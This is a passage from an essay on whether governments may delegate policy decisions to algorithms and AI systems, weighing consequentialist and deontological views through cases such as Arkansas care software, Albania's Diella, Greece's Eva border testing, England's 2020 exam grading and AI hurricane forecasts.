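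Their main example is the software that replaced home visits by nurses in Arkansas in 2016. It left nearly half of the people receiving care worse off, and it cut one amputee's care on the grounds that he had no foot problems. Agency officials admitted that they didn't know how it worked. In court, the agency and its partners conceded that they had missed the errors and, in many cases, lacked the expertise to find them. In Colorado, benefits software applied more than 900 rules that had never gone through public consultation, and caseworkers had to ask applicants whether they were beggars.

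Tucker's view that expertise isn't enough to justify delegation is compatible with this argument, because expertise could still be necessary. If it is, an agency that gives it up loses its claim to power, whatever else it has in its favour. Calo and Citron would still let agencies use the technology, but want them to choose tools that add to their expertise.

Cary Coglianese and David Lehr had been more optimistic in a 2017 article on "regulating by robot". They set out conditions under which machine learning can fit within existing American administrative law, including its requirements for reasons and judicial review. On this view, an agency could explain what its algorithm aims to do, what data it uses and how well it performed in tests, without tracing every calculation. Similarly, an inspector who fines a company for storing food too warm must show that the thermometer is accurate, but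 doesn't have to explain how it works. The Supreme Court has told judges to be especially deferential when agencies make predictions at the frontiers of science.

On this view, algorithms may strengthen democratic control. Their designers have to state the goal precisely, which could push legislators to write clearer laws, and software has no career to advance or friends to favour. Officials' decisions, by contrast, can vary widely. In one American social security office, some judges approved fewer than 10% of claims for disability benefits and others more than 90%. Coglianese and Lai add in *Algorithm vs. Algorithm* that government already runs on human "algorithms".

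Both sides can condemn the Arkansas system, which would have failed any serious test. They differ over how much an agency must understand about a system that passes. The thermometer analogy is convincing for forecasts, such as whether a bridge will need repairs, because engineers can check them later. It is weaker for how many hours of care a disabled person needs, because no independent measurement can confirm the answer. For those decisions, an agency needs people who know enough about disability to recognise an absurd result. Courts may also defer less than the analogy implies. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended the practice of accepting agencies' reasonable readings of ambiguous statutes, so an agency can't expect a court to accept a reading produced by an algorithm either.

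An agency could soon have access to an AI system with more expertise than its whole staff, which would answer part of Calo and Citron's complaint. But the legislature could consult the same system, so legislators' own lack of expertise would be a weaker reason to give the agency their power. They might still delegate because they have too little time to write thousands of detailed rules, or because they want to make a credible commitment.

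### What administrative law adds

Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, uses administrative law to decide which parts of governing AI people might leave to AI systems. Legislatures, like people who supervise AI, have to oversee bodies that know more than they do and may pursue different goals. Caputo draws five lessons:

- It is possible to balance an agency's freedom to act against the risk that it will stray from its purpose.
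- Delegation should have a specific and limited purpose, and some matters may be unsuitable for it.
- Rules about procedure can partly make up for a supervisor's lack of understanding.
- Public participation improves decisions and makes them more legitimate.
- Relying on someone else's greater expertise is sometimes sensible.

American law requires Congress to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and to be especially clear when it delegates major questions. Caputo suggests that people might similarly keep control of critical risk thresholds or the military use of autonomous AI, or at least supervise them closely. In other cases, an AI system could do the research and propose a safety threshold, which an accountable person could accept or reject.

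The lesson about procedure is the most useful for opaque systems but the hardest to transfer. Judges who can't tell whether an agency chose the right limit for a pollutant can still check whether it considered all the evidence and gave its real reasons, not ones it invented later. They can compare officials' stated reasons with memos and emails written before the decision. A language model's written reasons may not be its real ones, so a court that accepted them would be trusting the system it was supposed to check. Caputo hopes that research into the inner workings of AI will eventually let us learn more about a system's reasons than we can about an official's. If it does, an algorithm could meet the requirement to give real reasons better than an agency can.

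Public participation is easier to carry over to AI systems. American agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and respond to the important ones. An AI system could read every comment, including those a busy official would skip. The café owner could tell it that her street fills with tourists in August, which its data might not show. But she would have little influence if the system replied politely and had no obligation to reconsider, so someone would have to check whether comments ever changed a rule.

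### What two governments have delegated

Two governments have given AI systems positions that sound like political offices. The adviser that the United Arab Emirates planned for its cabinet would have no formal power to make decisions, so ministers would be delegating to it only if they would accept its advice even when it was bad.

Albania went further, at least in name. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, introduced Diella, the contract-awarding system that Livermore discusses, as minister for public procurement. But the presidential decree on the new government made Rama himself legally responsible for creating and running it. A human minister could propose a new procurement law or argue with colleagues about the budget, whereas a system that ranks bids decides individual cases. People still make the policy choices, such as how to weigh a low price against a good safety record.

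Procurement meets Tucker's third condition better than epidemic policy does. Governments often promise to award contracts honestly, and companies that don't believe them may not bother to bid, which leaves the contracts to firms with connections. A system that officials couldn't influence would make the promise more credible. But Tucker's solution requires insulation from the politicians who might break the promise, and the decree put the prime minister in charge of the system. The system could make it harder for a junior official to steer a contract to a relative, but it protects much less against steering by the prime minister's office.

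## Can consequentialism set its own limits, or does it need an independent principle?

Consequentialists can forbid some kinds of delegation, even when an official is sure it would do good. They distinguish a standard of rightness, which settles whether an act was right, from a method of deciding what to do. A hospital whose only goal is its patients' health may save more patients by making surgeons follow a checklist than by letting them judge each time whether a step is worth the trouble. A government could likewise judge itself only by outcomes and still give its officials fixed rules about which decisions they may hand over to an algorithm.

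Hardly any consequentialists think people should normally decide by calculating which act would do the most good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) gives four reasons. People often don't know what the consequences would be, and finding out can take more time and effort than the decision is worth. They also make mistakes, especially when in a hurry or when they have something to gain. Finally, people might stop trusting each other if everyone were ready to lie or steal whenever the calculation seemed to favour it, though some philosophers doubt that trust would break down.

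The philosopher Brad Hooker (2020), in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, compares two methods of deciding. The first leads to the best possible act 990 times out of 1,000 and to a disaster the other ten. The second never finds the best act but always comes close, and it may well do more good overall. The unsupervised epidemic algorithm had the same weakness as the first method, since it beat the panel 99 times out of 100 but still had the larger expected loss.

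An algorithm could avoid some of the problems people have when they calculate consequences, such as slowness and favouritism towards relatives. But the officials who decide whether to rely on it still have an interest in protecting their budgets. Citizens may also distrust a system that would stop their pensions whenever it calculated that the money would do more good elsewhere.

### Rules chosen for their results

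Act-consequentialists think an act is wrong if the person could have done something with better results, whatever the rules said. They use rules only to help them decide what to do. Rule-consequentialists think an act is wrong if it breaks the set of rules that would have the highest expected value if nearly everyone in each new generation accepted them.

Suppose the best rules forbid an agency to stop anyone's benefits unless an official agrees. One week the only official in a district is ill, so the software's decisions have to wait. The decisions are all correct, and the delay wastes £100,000. Act-consequentialists would say the agency used the right method but did the wrong thing, whereas rule-consequentialists would say it did the right thing. Hooker finds the act-consequentialist verdict strange because it condemns an act that someone chose by the recommended method. Act-consequentialists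 answer that an act can be wrong even if nobody should be blamed for it, because blame is appropriate only when it does some good.

Critics of rule-consequentialism ask why the rule shouldn't include an exception for weeks when the official is ill and the software is right. If rule-consequentialists add an exception wherever breaking a rule would do more good, they end up requiring exactly what act-consequentialists require. Rule-consequentialists reply that exceptions create temptation. A ministry that may skip human review "when the gains are large enough" will tend to judge the gains large when it wants to save money. Complicated rules are also harder to teach. In the encyclopedia's example, a complicated set of rules would do five units more good than a simple set once people had accepted it, but teaching it uses up seven units of good and teaching the simple set uses up one, so the simple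 set comes out one unit ahead.

This reply works well for rules about what officials may delegate. It works less well for the rules an algorithm follows afterwards, because software can easily store a million exceptions and has no budget to defend.

A second objection is that rule-consequentialists are inconsistent, since they claim to care about outcomes but keep rules that sometimes make outcomes worse. Hooker replies that the case for the theory doesn't have to start from a duty to do as much good as possible. He accepts it because he thinks it fits our considered moral convictions better than its rivals do and explains them with a single impartial principle. That removes the inconsistency, but critics of delegation can use the same reasoning. If the theory has to fit our conviction that promises bind us, then for anyone who also believes that governing well doesn't by itself give a right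 to govern, it should have to fit that conviction too.

### The long-term costs of delegation

Rule-consequentialists could forbid a delegation that looks good today if similar delegations tend to have bad results. The most familiar dangers are error and abuse. A minister may trust the people who run an algorithm now, but the next government might appoint worse ones, and a rule has to suit both governments.

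Officials may also forget how to do the work. Suppose the epidemic algorithm saves 100 more life-years per epidemic than the panel did, until a security breach forces the government to withdraw it. The panel is out of practice, and in each of the next four epidemics it loses 500 more life-years than it used to. Those 2,000 life-years cancel out what the algorithm saved in 20 epidemics. (These figures are invented, like those in the next example.) The government could keep the panel in practice by letting it handle every fifth epidemic, which would give up a fifth of the savings. This would also make the government less dependent on the algorithm's supplier, who could otherwise raise the price almost to the cost of training a new panel.

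The value of a delegation depends heavily on whether the government can reverse it. Take an algorithm with an 80% chance of saving 100 life-years in each of the next 20 epidemics and a 20% chance of costing an extra 500 each time. If the government can withdraw it after one bad epidemic, the expected gain is

(0.8 × 2,000) − (0.2 × 500) = 1,500 life-years.

If the government is stuck with it, the expected gain becomes a loss:

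(0.8 × 2,000) − (0.2 × 10,000) = −400 life-years.

*Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes how a government can get stuck with a system it has adopted. Once other services depend on a benefits system, replacing it may be impractical, so people who never had a say in adopting it must live with it. The paper also warns that harm can build up unnoticed. Each decision may look defensible while thousands of them together disadvantage one group, and reviewing appeals one at a time won't reveal the pattern. A House of Lords Library briefing describes a "passive loss of control" that could happen if people stopped properly overseeing AI systems.

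Given such costs, a rule-consequentialist could defend quite strict limits. Every delegation might need an expiry date, and officials might have to make a share of the decisions themselves. Some powers might never be delegated. If an algorithm controlled elections, for example, a fault in it could prevent voters from correcting mistakes anywhere else.

All these limits depend on facts that could change. Lost skills would matter less if a second supplier's system could take over on the day the first one failed. Keeping officials in charge also does long-term harm, since a government that refused a good algorithm for 20 epidemics would lose 2,000 life-years. Rule-consequentialists have a reason to be cautious, because social change often has unforeseen bad effects. But in the version the encyclopedia sets out, this reason favours existing rules only over alternatives with the same expected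 value.

### Reasons that a government keeps secret

In Starke and Lünich's experiment, people were less willing to accept an EU budget if they believed an AI system had decided it alone. Suppose a health ministry learns from this and tells the public that a panel of doctors sets epidemic policy, when an algorithm does. More people follow the rules as a result, and fewer die. Many of us would think the ministry had acted wrongly even if nobody ever found out.

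The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought secrecy could sometimes make an action right that would otherwise be wrong. He also saw that this opinion would do harm if it became popular, so he concluded that it "should itself be kept comparatively secret" (reproduced in Pomona College's *Utilitarianism as an esoteric doctrine*, 2006).

Bernard Williams called this "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of British colonial governors. A few people know the real reasons for a policy and manage a population they don't trust with those reasons. Williams (2009), in *The point of view of the universe*, traces the problem to a gap between the impartial theory and the attachments and habits that make people who they are. An algorithm could widen this gap, because the calculations would happen inside the system and even most ministers would see only the resulting rules.

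Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defend Sidgwick in *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010). They accept that consequentialists must sometimes approve of secrecy, and argue that we can accept the theory while disliking some of its implications. A consequentialist would usually advise the ministry to tell the truth, because dozens of engineers would know the secret and a leak would destroy public trust before the next epidemic. That is good advice, but it makes the wrongness of the lie depend on the risk of discovery.

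Rule-consequentialists have a firmer answer. Many of them judge rules by what would happen if society taught them to everyone, and a rule that everyone learns can't be secret. If schools taught that ministries may lie about who makes decisions, people would stop believing ministries. But these rule-consequentialists need a reason to assume that everyone learns the same rules, since officials might do more good with one set and the public with another. Anyone who would reject separate rules even if they did more good seems to value openness apart from its results.

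Robert Goodin tried to turn Williams's insult into a virtue in his 1995 book *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy*, arguing that utilitarianism suits governments better than private individuals. People know a great deal about their own friends and circumstances, while officials know mostly averages and totals and have to make general policies for strangers. Since people can't follow general rules they haven't heard of, such a government would have to work largely in the open. AI may undermine this defence, because an algorithm with access to everyone's medical, tax and phone records would have much more than averages to work from and could send each household its own orders. The government might then be able to govern without publishing general rules.

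### What people could reasonably endorse

Other philosophers think some limits hold no matter how good the results of crossing them would be. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *What Can Agents Reasonably Endorse?*, derive such a limit from respect for people's autonomy, their ability to work out what matters to them and live by it. Under their reasonable endorsement test, an action is permissible only if it fits principles that everyone subject to it could reasonably endorse. A person can endorse a principle because it suits their own values or because it sets fair terms for living with others. The test resembles Estlund's demand that power be acceptable from every qualified point of view, but it applies to any action, whether or not a government is involved.

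They apply it to IMPACT, a scoring system that the public schools in Washington, DC used to identify ineffective teachers. The schools dismissed roughly the lowest-scoring 2% of teachers in 2010 and 5% in 2011. A large part of the score came from an estimate of how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results. To decide whether teachers could endorse such a system, Rubel and colleagues consider

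- whether it is reliable, which is doubtful when poverty affects test results as well as teaching does
- whether it judges people on things they are responsible for, unlike a classroom with no air conditioning
- how much is at stake, since teachers might welcome even an unreliable score as private feedback but not as grounds for dismissal
- whether some groups bear more of the burden for no good reason, as minority teachers in poor districts may have done

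A consequentialist could object to IMPACT on much the same grounds. The two approaches differ more clearly in the case of Eric Loomis, whose judge cited a COMPAS risk score. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2020), in *Algorithms, Agency, and Respect for Persons*, point out that Loomis may have received the same sentence without the score. If so, the score may have done him no harm. They think the court still wronged him, because he couldn't understand how the tool had assessed him, and so couldn't use that to argue his case. Consequentialists could count this as a loss, but they would let a large enough saving outweigh it, as with the benefits appeals office.

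Utilitarians have their own reasons to respect autonomy. According to Rubel and colleagues, John Stuart Mill could say that people usually know best how to pursue what they value, and that being able to do so is part of living well. If an algorithm knew people better than they knew themselves, the first reason would no longer apply, but the second would.

The test limits how a government delegates policy choices more than whether it does, since the café owner could reasonably endorse an epidemic algorithm that was accurate and shared the burdens fairly. Results also affect what counts as reasonable. Rubel and colleagues say it can be unreasonable to reject an arrangement that burdens you less than the alternatives would burden others. It might therefore be unreasonable for a citizen to refuse a much safer epidemic policy only because an algorithm had chosen it.

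### Freedom from arbitrary power

Pettit's idea that people are unfree under a power they can't control suggests another limit. It would forbid a government from subjecting claimants to a benefits algorithm that only the supplier could change, however well the supplier behaved.

Freedom from domination looks like an independent moral principle, but Pettit, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists among the most influential act-consequentialists, treats it as a goal for governments to promote. Promoting this freedom overall can conflict with never violating it. For example, the American social security office whose judges decided disability claims so inconsistently could adopt a company's algorithm that treated all claimants alike but that nobody outside the company could control. A government that wanted to reduce arbitrary power overall might accept the algorithm, because it would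 free claimants from dozens of unpredictable judges. A government that believed it must never create arbitrary power would have to refuse and look for another way to restrain the judges.

Consequentialists can accommodate any version except the one that treats this freedom as a strict limit. That version still permits a good deal of delegation, because it rules out a system only if the people subject to it can't control it.

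### Decisions that no algorithm may make

Engin and colleagues would also forbid delegating some decisions even to systems under full public control. They defend a "non-delegable core" of government decisions, an idea Zeynep Engin and David Hand proposed in 2025. The core contains decisions that determine fundamental rights, exercise coercive power, have irreversible consequences or call for moral judgement that nobody can fully specify in advance. In their view, a human must take part in making each of these decisions and answer for it. Supervising from a distance or reviewing the result afterwards isn't enough.

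In the 1970s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued that computers should never make certain decisions because they lack compassion and wisdom. A computer with enough of both would meet his objection, but not that of Engin and colleagues, who take no position on how good a machine's decisions might become. They argue that a machine can't bear responsibility, so if authority passes from voters to parliament to a minister and then to an algorithm, nobody is responsible for the final decision. They think better algorithms make the problem worse, because a more reliable system is harder for an official to contradict, and an official who always defers has delegated the decision.

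They reply to three objections:

- People write the rules that the algorithm follows. Engin and colleagues answer that the core consists of decisions for which nobody can write adequate rules beforehand.
- A second AI system could check the first. This makes the chain of authority longer, but it still doesn't end with a person.
- Algorithms can be more consistent than officials and easier to inspect and contest. They agree, but say that this improves the decision without providing anyone to answer for it.

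Their answer about rules doesn't cover everything they put in the core. A parking fine is coercive, yet a council can state the rule for it in one sentence. Unless automatic parking fines are illegitimate, which is hard to believe, coercion alone isn't enough to put a decision in the core. They leave drawing the boundary in particular fields to later work.

When an algorithm decides, the minister who made its orders binding is still responsible. Engin and colleagues could respond that the minister answers for adopting the system, whereas the café owner wants someone to answer for closing her café. Her demand is fair if the order involved judgement, but less so if it followed mechanically from a rule parliament passed.

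The principle allows algorithms to advise governments extensively. Engin and colleagues say that a government also fails the public if it refuses to use a system that would clearly help. So they give governments a reason to consult algorithms without obeying them, and that reason doesn't weaken as the algorithms improve.

### The British call for human control

On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) calls this a "core principle", and the word "always" suggests that no benefit could justify an exception.

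Most of the reasons Burnham gave concerned risk. In the transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), he quotes a letter from the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. The letter warned, with much uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. He also reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the institute added there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

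If risk were the only reason for human control, the case for it would weaken once researchers could show that a powerful system was safe. But Burnham also said that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public". That is a claim about who should decide, and it could apply to a safe system too. The word "always" doesn't show that the rule rests on more than risk. A rule-consequentialist could defend an absolute rule purely on grounds of risk, because every developer would be tempted to claim an exception for safe systems.

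A better test is what Britain should do if other countries refuse to agree. Someone worried about risk might then see little point in acting alone, since Britain would make sacrifices while the danger remained. Hooker reports that Derek Parfit made a similar point in defence of rule-consequentialism, arguing that the best rules would tell people not to make sacrifices that do no good. Someone who thinks governments owe their citizens human control would want Britain to keep it whatever other countries did. Burnham has said he wants a G20 agreement, but not what should happen without one, so his statements fit either view.

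His proposal also demands less than the non-delegable core. Its guardrail on control requires that AI do what people want and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. An epidemic algorithm could issue binding orders and still meet that standard if officials could switch it off.

### An accurate but cruel inquiry

Danaher describes an inquiry that reaches more accurate findings by treating its witnesses cruelly. The case doesn't involve an algorithm, but it shows where consequentialists and their critics disagree. If consequentialists count the witnesses' suffering as a bad outcome, they have to say how much accuracy would make up for it.

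Suppose that cruelty to one witness would let the inquiry uncover a fraud and return £10 to each of a million people. Someone who adds up gains and losses must weigh the witness's suffering against the total refunded, and if a million refunds don't outweigh it, a billion might. Some consequentialists give extra weight to people who are worse off, which raises the number of refunds required, but a large enough number would still justify the cruelty. Rubel and colleagues belong to a tradition that considers each person separately. The witness has a strong complaint against the cruelty, and nobody has a comparable complaint about losing £10, however many others have lost the same amount.

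Rule-consequentialists would also forbid the cruelty, because investigators allowed to be cruel would be cruel even when it didn't help, and witnesses would stop coming forward. Hooker's preferred rules do allow exceptions to prevent a disaster, but a million losses of £10 are hardly a disaster. So rule-consequentialists and Rubel and colleagues would give the inquiry the same instructions. They would disagree only if cruelty reliably produced the truth, investigators never misused it and the public felt safer with it. Rule-consequentialists would then have to permit it, even though the witness's complaint would be as strong as before.

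The non-delegable core does not protect the witness, since a human judge could order the cruelty and answer for it. Because the core only limits who may decide, a separate principle is needed to limit what governments may do to people.

### An algorithm that is better on every count

Now suppose that an algorithm would produce better results than human officials on every count, including the long-term effects on skills, dependence and the risk of abuse. Applied to this case, the views give different answers:

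| View | May the algorithm decide? |
|---|---|
| Act-consequentialism | Yes, because keeping officials in charge would do less good |
| Rule-consequentialism | Yes, if people can tell such an algorithm from one that only seems better |
| Reasonable endorsement | Probably, if it treats each person fairly |
| Freedom from arbitrary power | Only if the people it governs can control it |
| Non-delegable core | No, for decisions in the core |

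An algorithm that is better on every count is harder to imagine than it sounds. If the counts include citizens governing themselves, an algorithm that rules in their place can't be better on all of them. If the counts leave out self-government, a consequentialist who values it can still reject the algorithm.

Officials would also have to recognise the better algorithm. A rule that allowed delegation to any system better on every count would invite every supplier to claim that its product qualified, and nobody could confirm the long-term effects for many years. The best rule might therefore forbid handing over power even to an algorithm that really was better. An act-consequentialist would have to say that officials who obeyed the rule in such a case had done the wrong thing, though they had no way of knowing it.

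If people could recognise the algorithm, refusing to use it would have victims. Suppose it would convict one innocent person a year and human judges convict 20. Engin and colleagues could suggest that judges take its advice, which might save most of the other 19. But a judge who was less accurate than the algorithm would save the most people by always following its advice, which Engin and colleagues themselves count as delegation. To keep the decision human, the judge would sometimes have to overrule the algorithm, and would usually be wrong to do so.

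It is hard to see how a government could justify those extra convictions to the people in prison by saying that a human had taken responsibility for each one. The demand for public control is easier to defend to them, because an appeal court could overturn the algorithm's mistakes, and parliament could withdraw the algorithm if it got worse, without a judge having to review every verdict.

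## Does a crisis change the answer?

Appeals, explanations and votes in parliament take time that a government facing an emergency may say it doesn't have. In 2020 the Covid-19 pandemic led Greece and England to use algorithms in new ways, with very different results.

### Choosing whom to test in Greece

When Greece reopened to tourists in the summer of 2020, it could test only about one arriving household in six. From early August until about the end of October, a system called Eva chose which travellers to test at all 40 points of entry. *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning* describes how Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues built Eva with the Greek government and how well it worked.

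At least 24 hours before arriving, each household filled in a form saying where it was coming from, when and where it would enter Greece, and the age and sex of the person completing the form. Eva combined these facts with test results from the previous 14 days to estimate how common infection was among each type of traveller. In practice a type was a country or a region within one, because age and sex never helped to predict the results. Only about two travellers in 1,000 were infected, so one positive test could make infection seem common in a country with few visitors. The designers therefore used a statistical method that gives less weight to estimates based on few tests.

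If Eva had spent every test on the types that looked riskiest, within days it would have had no recent results for the others and could have missed an outbreak among them. It therefore gave each type a score that rose with both the estimated infection rate and the uncertainty of that estimate. Testing a type reduced the uncertainty and so lowered its score. Laboratories took up to two days to return results, so Eva also allowed for what the pending tests were likely to reveal.

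The designers tuned the system so that every type of traveller with enough arrivals got at least 500 tests a fortnight, roughly the number needed to tell an infection rate of 0.5% from one of 0.1%. After a peak in mid-August, about 40% of the tests went to travellers whom a system that targeted only known risks would not have tested.

In August and September, Eva found an estimated 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as random testing would have found with the same number of tests. The advantage fell to 1.36 times in October, when fewer tourists came and Greece could test a larger share of them. In the peak season, Eva also found 1.25 to 1.45 times as many as it would have if it had targeted countries by their published cases, deaths or rates of positive tests.

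Greece never ran random testing alongside Eva, so Bastani and colleagues had to estimate how many infections it would have found. To illustrate their method with invented numbers, suppose 1,000 travellers arrive from one country and 3,000 from another. Eva tests 500 of the first group and finds ten infections, then tests 300 of the second and finds two. Random testing would have divided the same 800 tests in proportion to arrivals, covering 200 of the first group and 600 of the second. At the infection rates Eva found, it would have found four infections in each group, or eight in total. Eva's total of 12 is 1.5 times as many.

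This works because Eva picked people at random within each type, so those it tested should resemble those it didn't. That makes the estimate fairly convincing, though it comes from the team that designed Eva. The estimate also covers infections detected at the border, not illnesses prevented in Greece.

Officials kept several decisions for themselves. They set the number of tests available at each port, and a committee of experts decided which kinds of test to allow. Officials also decided which countries to "grey-list", requiring travellers from them to show a negative test before they came. Grey-listing a country cut non-essential travel from it by about 39%. In theory, the designers could have calculated the best infection rate at which to grey-list a country. But they struggled to get officials to say how much tourism they would give up to keep out a given number of infections, and officials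 also wanted to be free to consider other things. So Eva suggested countries to grey-list, and the Covid-19 taskforce and the prime minister's office decided.

### Grading pupils in England

England cancelled its school exams in March 2020. Gavin Williamson, the education secretary, told the exam regulator, Ofqual, to ensure as far as possible that the distribution of grades was similar to that of previous years. Teachers proposed a grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject. For most classes, Ofqual's algorithm used the rankings but not the proposed grades.

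It began with the grades that a school's earlier pupils had achieved in the subject, then adjusted them if this year's pupils had done better or worse in previous exams. Suppose that 10% of a school's physics pupils had usually got an A and 30% a B, and that this year's 20 pupils had a similar record. The top two would get an A and the next six a B. The third, fourth and fifth would get a B even if their teacher thought they deserved an A. In very small classes, where past results were a poor guide, Ofqual used the teachers' grades instead. That tended to favour private schools, which have more small classes.

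The algorithm lowered nearly 40% of the A-level grades that teachers had proposed. Ofqual published the results on 13 August, pupils protested, and the government withdrew the calculated grades four days later. Pupils then received their teacher's grade, or the algorithm's if that was higher.

Ofqual was reasonably concerned that teachers' grades were generous. Using them raised the share of A-levels graded A or A* from about a quarter in 2019 to about 38%. That was unfair to pupils in other years, and some universities had to find room for more students than planned. The algorithm did well if we judge it only by whether it kept the overall grade distribution steady.

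The third-ranked physics pupil could accept all of this and still object. She wanted a grade for her own work, and nothing she had done could change how many As her school received. Rubel and colleagues similarly criticised the IMPACT teacher scores for judging people partly on things they weren't responsible for. A consequentialist can agree that accurate individual grades matter, since universities use them to choose students. But the pupil's complaint would remain even if the error in her grade and the error in someone else's cancelled out, leaving every university with students who were just as able.

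Eva also treated people according to the results of others from the same place. But an uninfected traveller whom it selected for testing lost a day or two in isolation before the test corrected the mistake. A pupil given the wrong grade could lose a university place, and since nobody had sat the exam, no result would ever reveal the error. Pupils are also supposed to earn their grades, whereas travellers had no reason to think they deserved to avoid a test.

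The emergency probably didn't make the algorithm necessary. Ofqual later told a parliamentary committee that its first choice had been to hold exams with pupils spaced apart, and its second to delay them. The algorithm looked unavoidable only after ministers had ruled out both options.

### Forecasting hurricanes

In October 2026 Hurricane Isaias approached the American Gulf Coast. KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias* reports that the centre's forecasters stayed close to the predictions of a Google DeepMind AI model from their first advisory. Models that simulate the physics of the atmosphere disagreed with one another and mostly predicted a weaker storm on a different track. According to KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026), those models initially predicted that Isaias would head towards south-eastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's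 predicted the western Florida Panhandle, where it came ashore. The centre's own forecast, a blend of several models, was better at predicting the storm's strength.

The forecasters can't say why the model was right. Michael Lowry, a hurricane specialist, told NPR that such models can seem like a "black box", and Brian McNoldy, a researcher at the University of Miami, said this made him and his colleagues a little uncomfortable. But the forecasters had other reasons to rely on the model. The centre had helped Google train it on the centre's own storm records, and in 2025 it had helped them predict the rapid strengthening of Hurricane Melissa almost three days before the storm reached Jamaica. Forecasters can also check a hurricane forecast within days, so a good model can build up a record quickly.

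People still have to interpret the output. Dan Brown, the centre's head of operations, said in the Straits Times article *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* that individual models can "wildly flip" from one run to the next. Specialists use live data from aircraft and satellites to judge which models best fit the storm. They also smooth out changes between updates, because people can't prepare sensibly if the advice reverses every six hours.

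Even with a forecast, someone has to decide who should leave home. A modest chance of flooding might justify evacuating a barrier island but not a city, where the evacuation itself can kill people. Reports differ on who gave the orders for Hurricane Isaias. WTXL's *Franklin County orders mandatory evacuation ahead of Isaias* (2026) attributes the order to the county, while The Pulse of NH's *Hurricane Isaias prompts evacuation orders for Florida, Alabama counties* (2026) says that Florida's governor ordered the evacuation of Franklin and six other counties. Either way, people made the decision, and voters could ask them to defend it. Few county officials could have second-guessed the forecast, so they had in effect delegated the prediction but kept the decision about how to respond.

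### Less time and worse evidence

Speed is the best argument for giving algorithms more power in a crisis. If infections double every three days, they grow about fivefold during a week of deliberation, so a mediocre decision today may do more good than an excellent one next week.

But a crisis also makes past data less reliable, as Sætra noted of the models that Covid-19 disrupted. The earlier epidemic example can show both effects. In it, the panel lost 1,000 life-years on average, while the algorithm usually lost 900 but had a 1% chance of losing 15,000. Suppose the panel's slowness costs another 300 life-years in a fast-moving epidemic, and that the chance of the algorithm failing rises to 5% if the disease is new. (These figures are also invented.)

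| Situation | Panel's expected loss | Algorithm's expected loss without review |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary epidemic | 1,000 | 1,041 |
| Fast epidemic of a familiar disease | 1,300 | 1,041 |
| Fast epidemic of a new disease | 1,300 | 1,605 |

In an emergency, the algorithm is worth using if its chance of failure is below about 2.8%, up from about 0.7% without the urgency. Whether it meets that limit depends on how unfamiliar the emergency is. In the third case, reviewers who caught half the failures would reduce the algorithm's loss to about 1,253 life-years, slightly less than the panel's. But if the review caused a delay that lost more than 48 life-years, the panel would again be better. A government that wants to use the algorithm in an emergency should therefore have reviewers ready beforehand who can finish within hours.

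New conditions can mislead experts too. The figures rest on the generous assumption that the panel does as well against a new disease as a familiar one. Greek officials might have relied on each country's published cases and deaths, as the European Union proposed. When Bastani and colleagues tried to use such data to predict which countries were sending travellers with high infection rates, they did barely better than guessing. Published case numbers also tended to lag about nine days behind infections among travellers.

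Eva dealt with the problem by discarding old results and continually collecting new ones. *Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions*, a companion paper on the system's design, explains that infection rates changed so much that old test results became uninformative. This solution needs quick feedback. A border test gives a result within two days, but a government may wait weeks to see the effect of closing schools, and by then it may have changed several other policies.

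More capable AI could help where there is little data. A current language model can read every early case report overnight and reason from what scientists know about related viruses, which a system like Eva can't do. That should lower the chance of failure in a new epidemic, but a government could not use the model's performance in familiar epidemics to learn by how much.

### When moral limits give way

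Even a government that knew which choice would save the most lives would have to ask whether the crisis allowed it to do things that are normally wrong. Consequentialists need no special theory of emergencies, because they weigh outcomes the same way in a crisis as at any other time. Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong even when they would do more good. Absolutists among them think some of these limits apply whatever the stakes, while threshold deontologists think the limits apply only until enough is at stake.

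Michael Moore, an American legal philosopher, compares such a limit to a dam. Water can rise a long way behind it before spilling over. In the earlier example, an algorithm proposed to save fifty life-years by sealing off a poor district and denying its residents treatment. A threshold deontologist would reject this plan even if it saved 5,000 life-years, but might accept it if it were the only way to save a million people. They could still say that the plan had wronged the residents and that the state owed the survivors compensation, whereas a simple consequentialist would think the state had nothing to make up for.

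The philosopher Michael Walzer gives the best-known account of an exception for governments. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), he argues that states must not deliberately attack civilians, except perhaps in a "supreme emergency". The danger must be imminent and extraordinary, such as the enslavement or massacre of a people, rather than an ordinary defeat. Walzer thought Britain may have been in this position when it began to bomb German cities, since it faced a Nazi victory and had few other ways of fighting back. He still held that leaders who override such a basic limit take on guilt.

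The exception also requires that the terrible act have a real chance of averting the extreme danger. A British government study in August 1941 found that only about a third of the bombers whose crews reported attacking their target had come within five miles of it.

Critics object that Walzer favours states. He does not think an individual may kill innocent people to save their own life, so it isn't obvious why a political community may do so to save itself. He answers that a community passes on a way of life from one generation to the next, and that its destruction is a different kind of loss. Someone who thinks that only individuals ultimately matter will find this hard to accept, although they could still allow an exception if enough people would otherwise die.

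Rule-consequentialists reach a similar exception through a different argument. The best rules include one telling people to prevent disasters, even if that means breaking a promise or another rule, because a society that kept its rules through every catastrophe would do much worse. Rule-consequentialists rejected an exception for large gains because ministries would abuse it, but disasters are rarer than large gains and harder to fake. The disaster exception is safer, though, only if the people who apply it interpret "disaster" narrowly.

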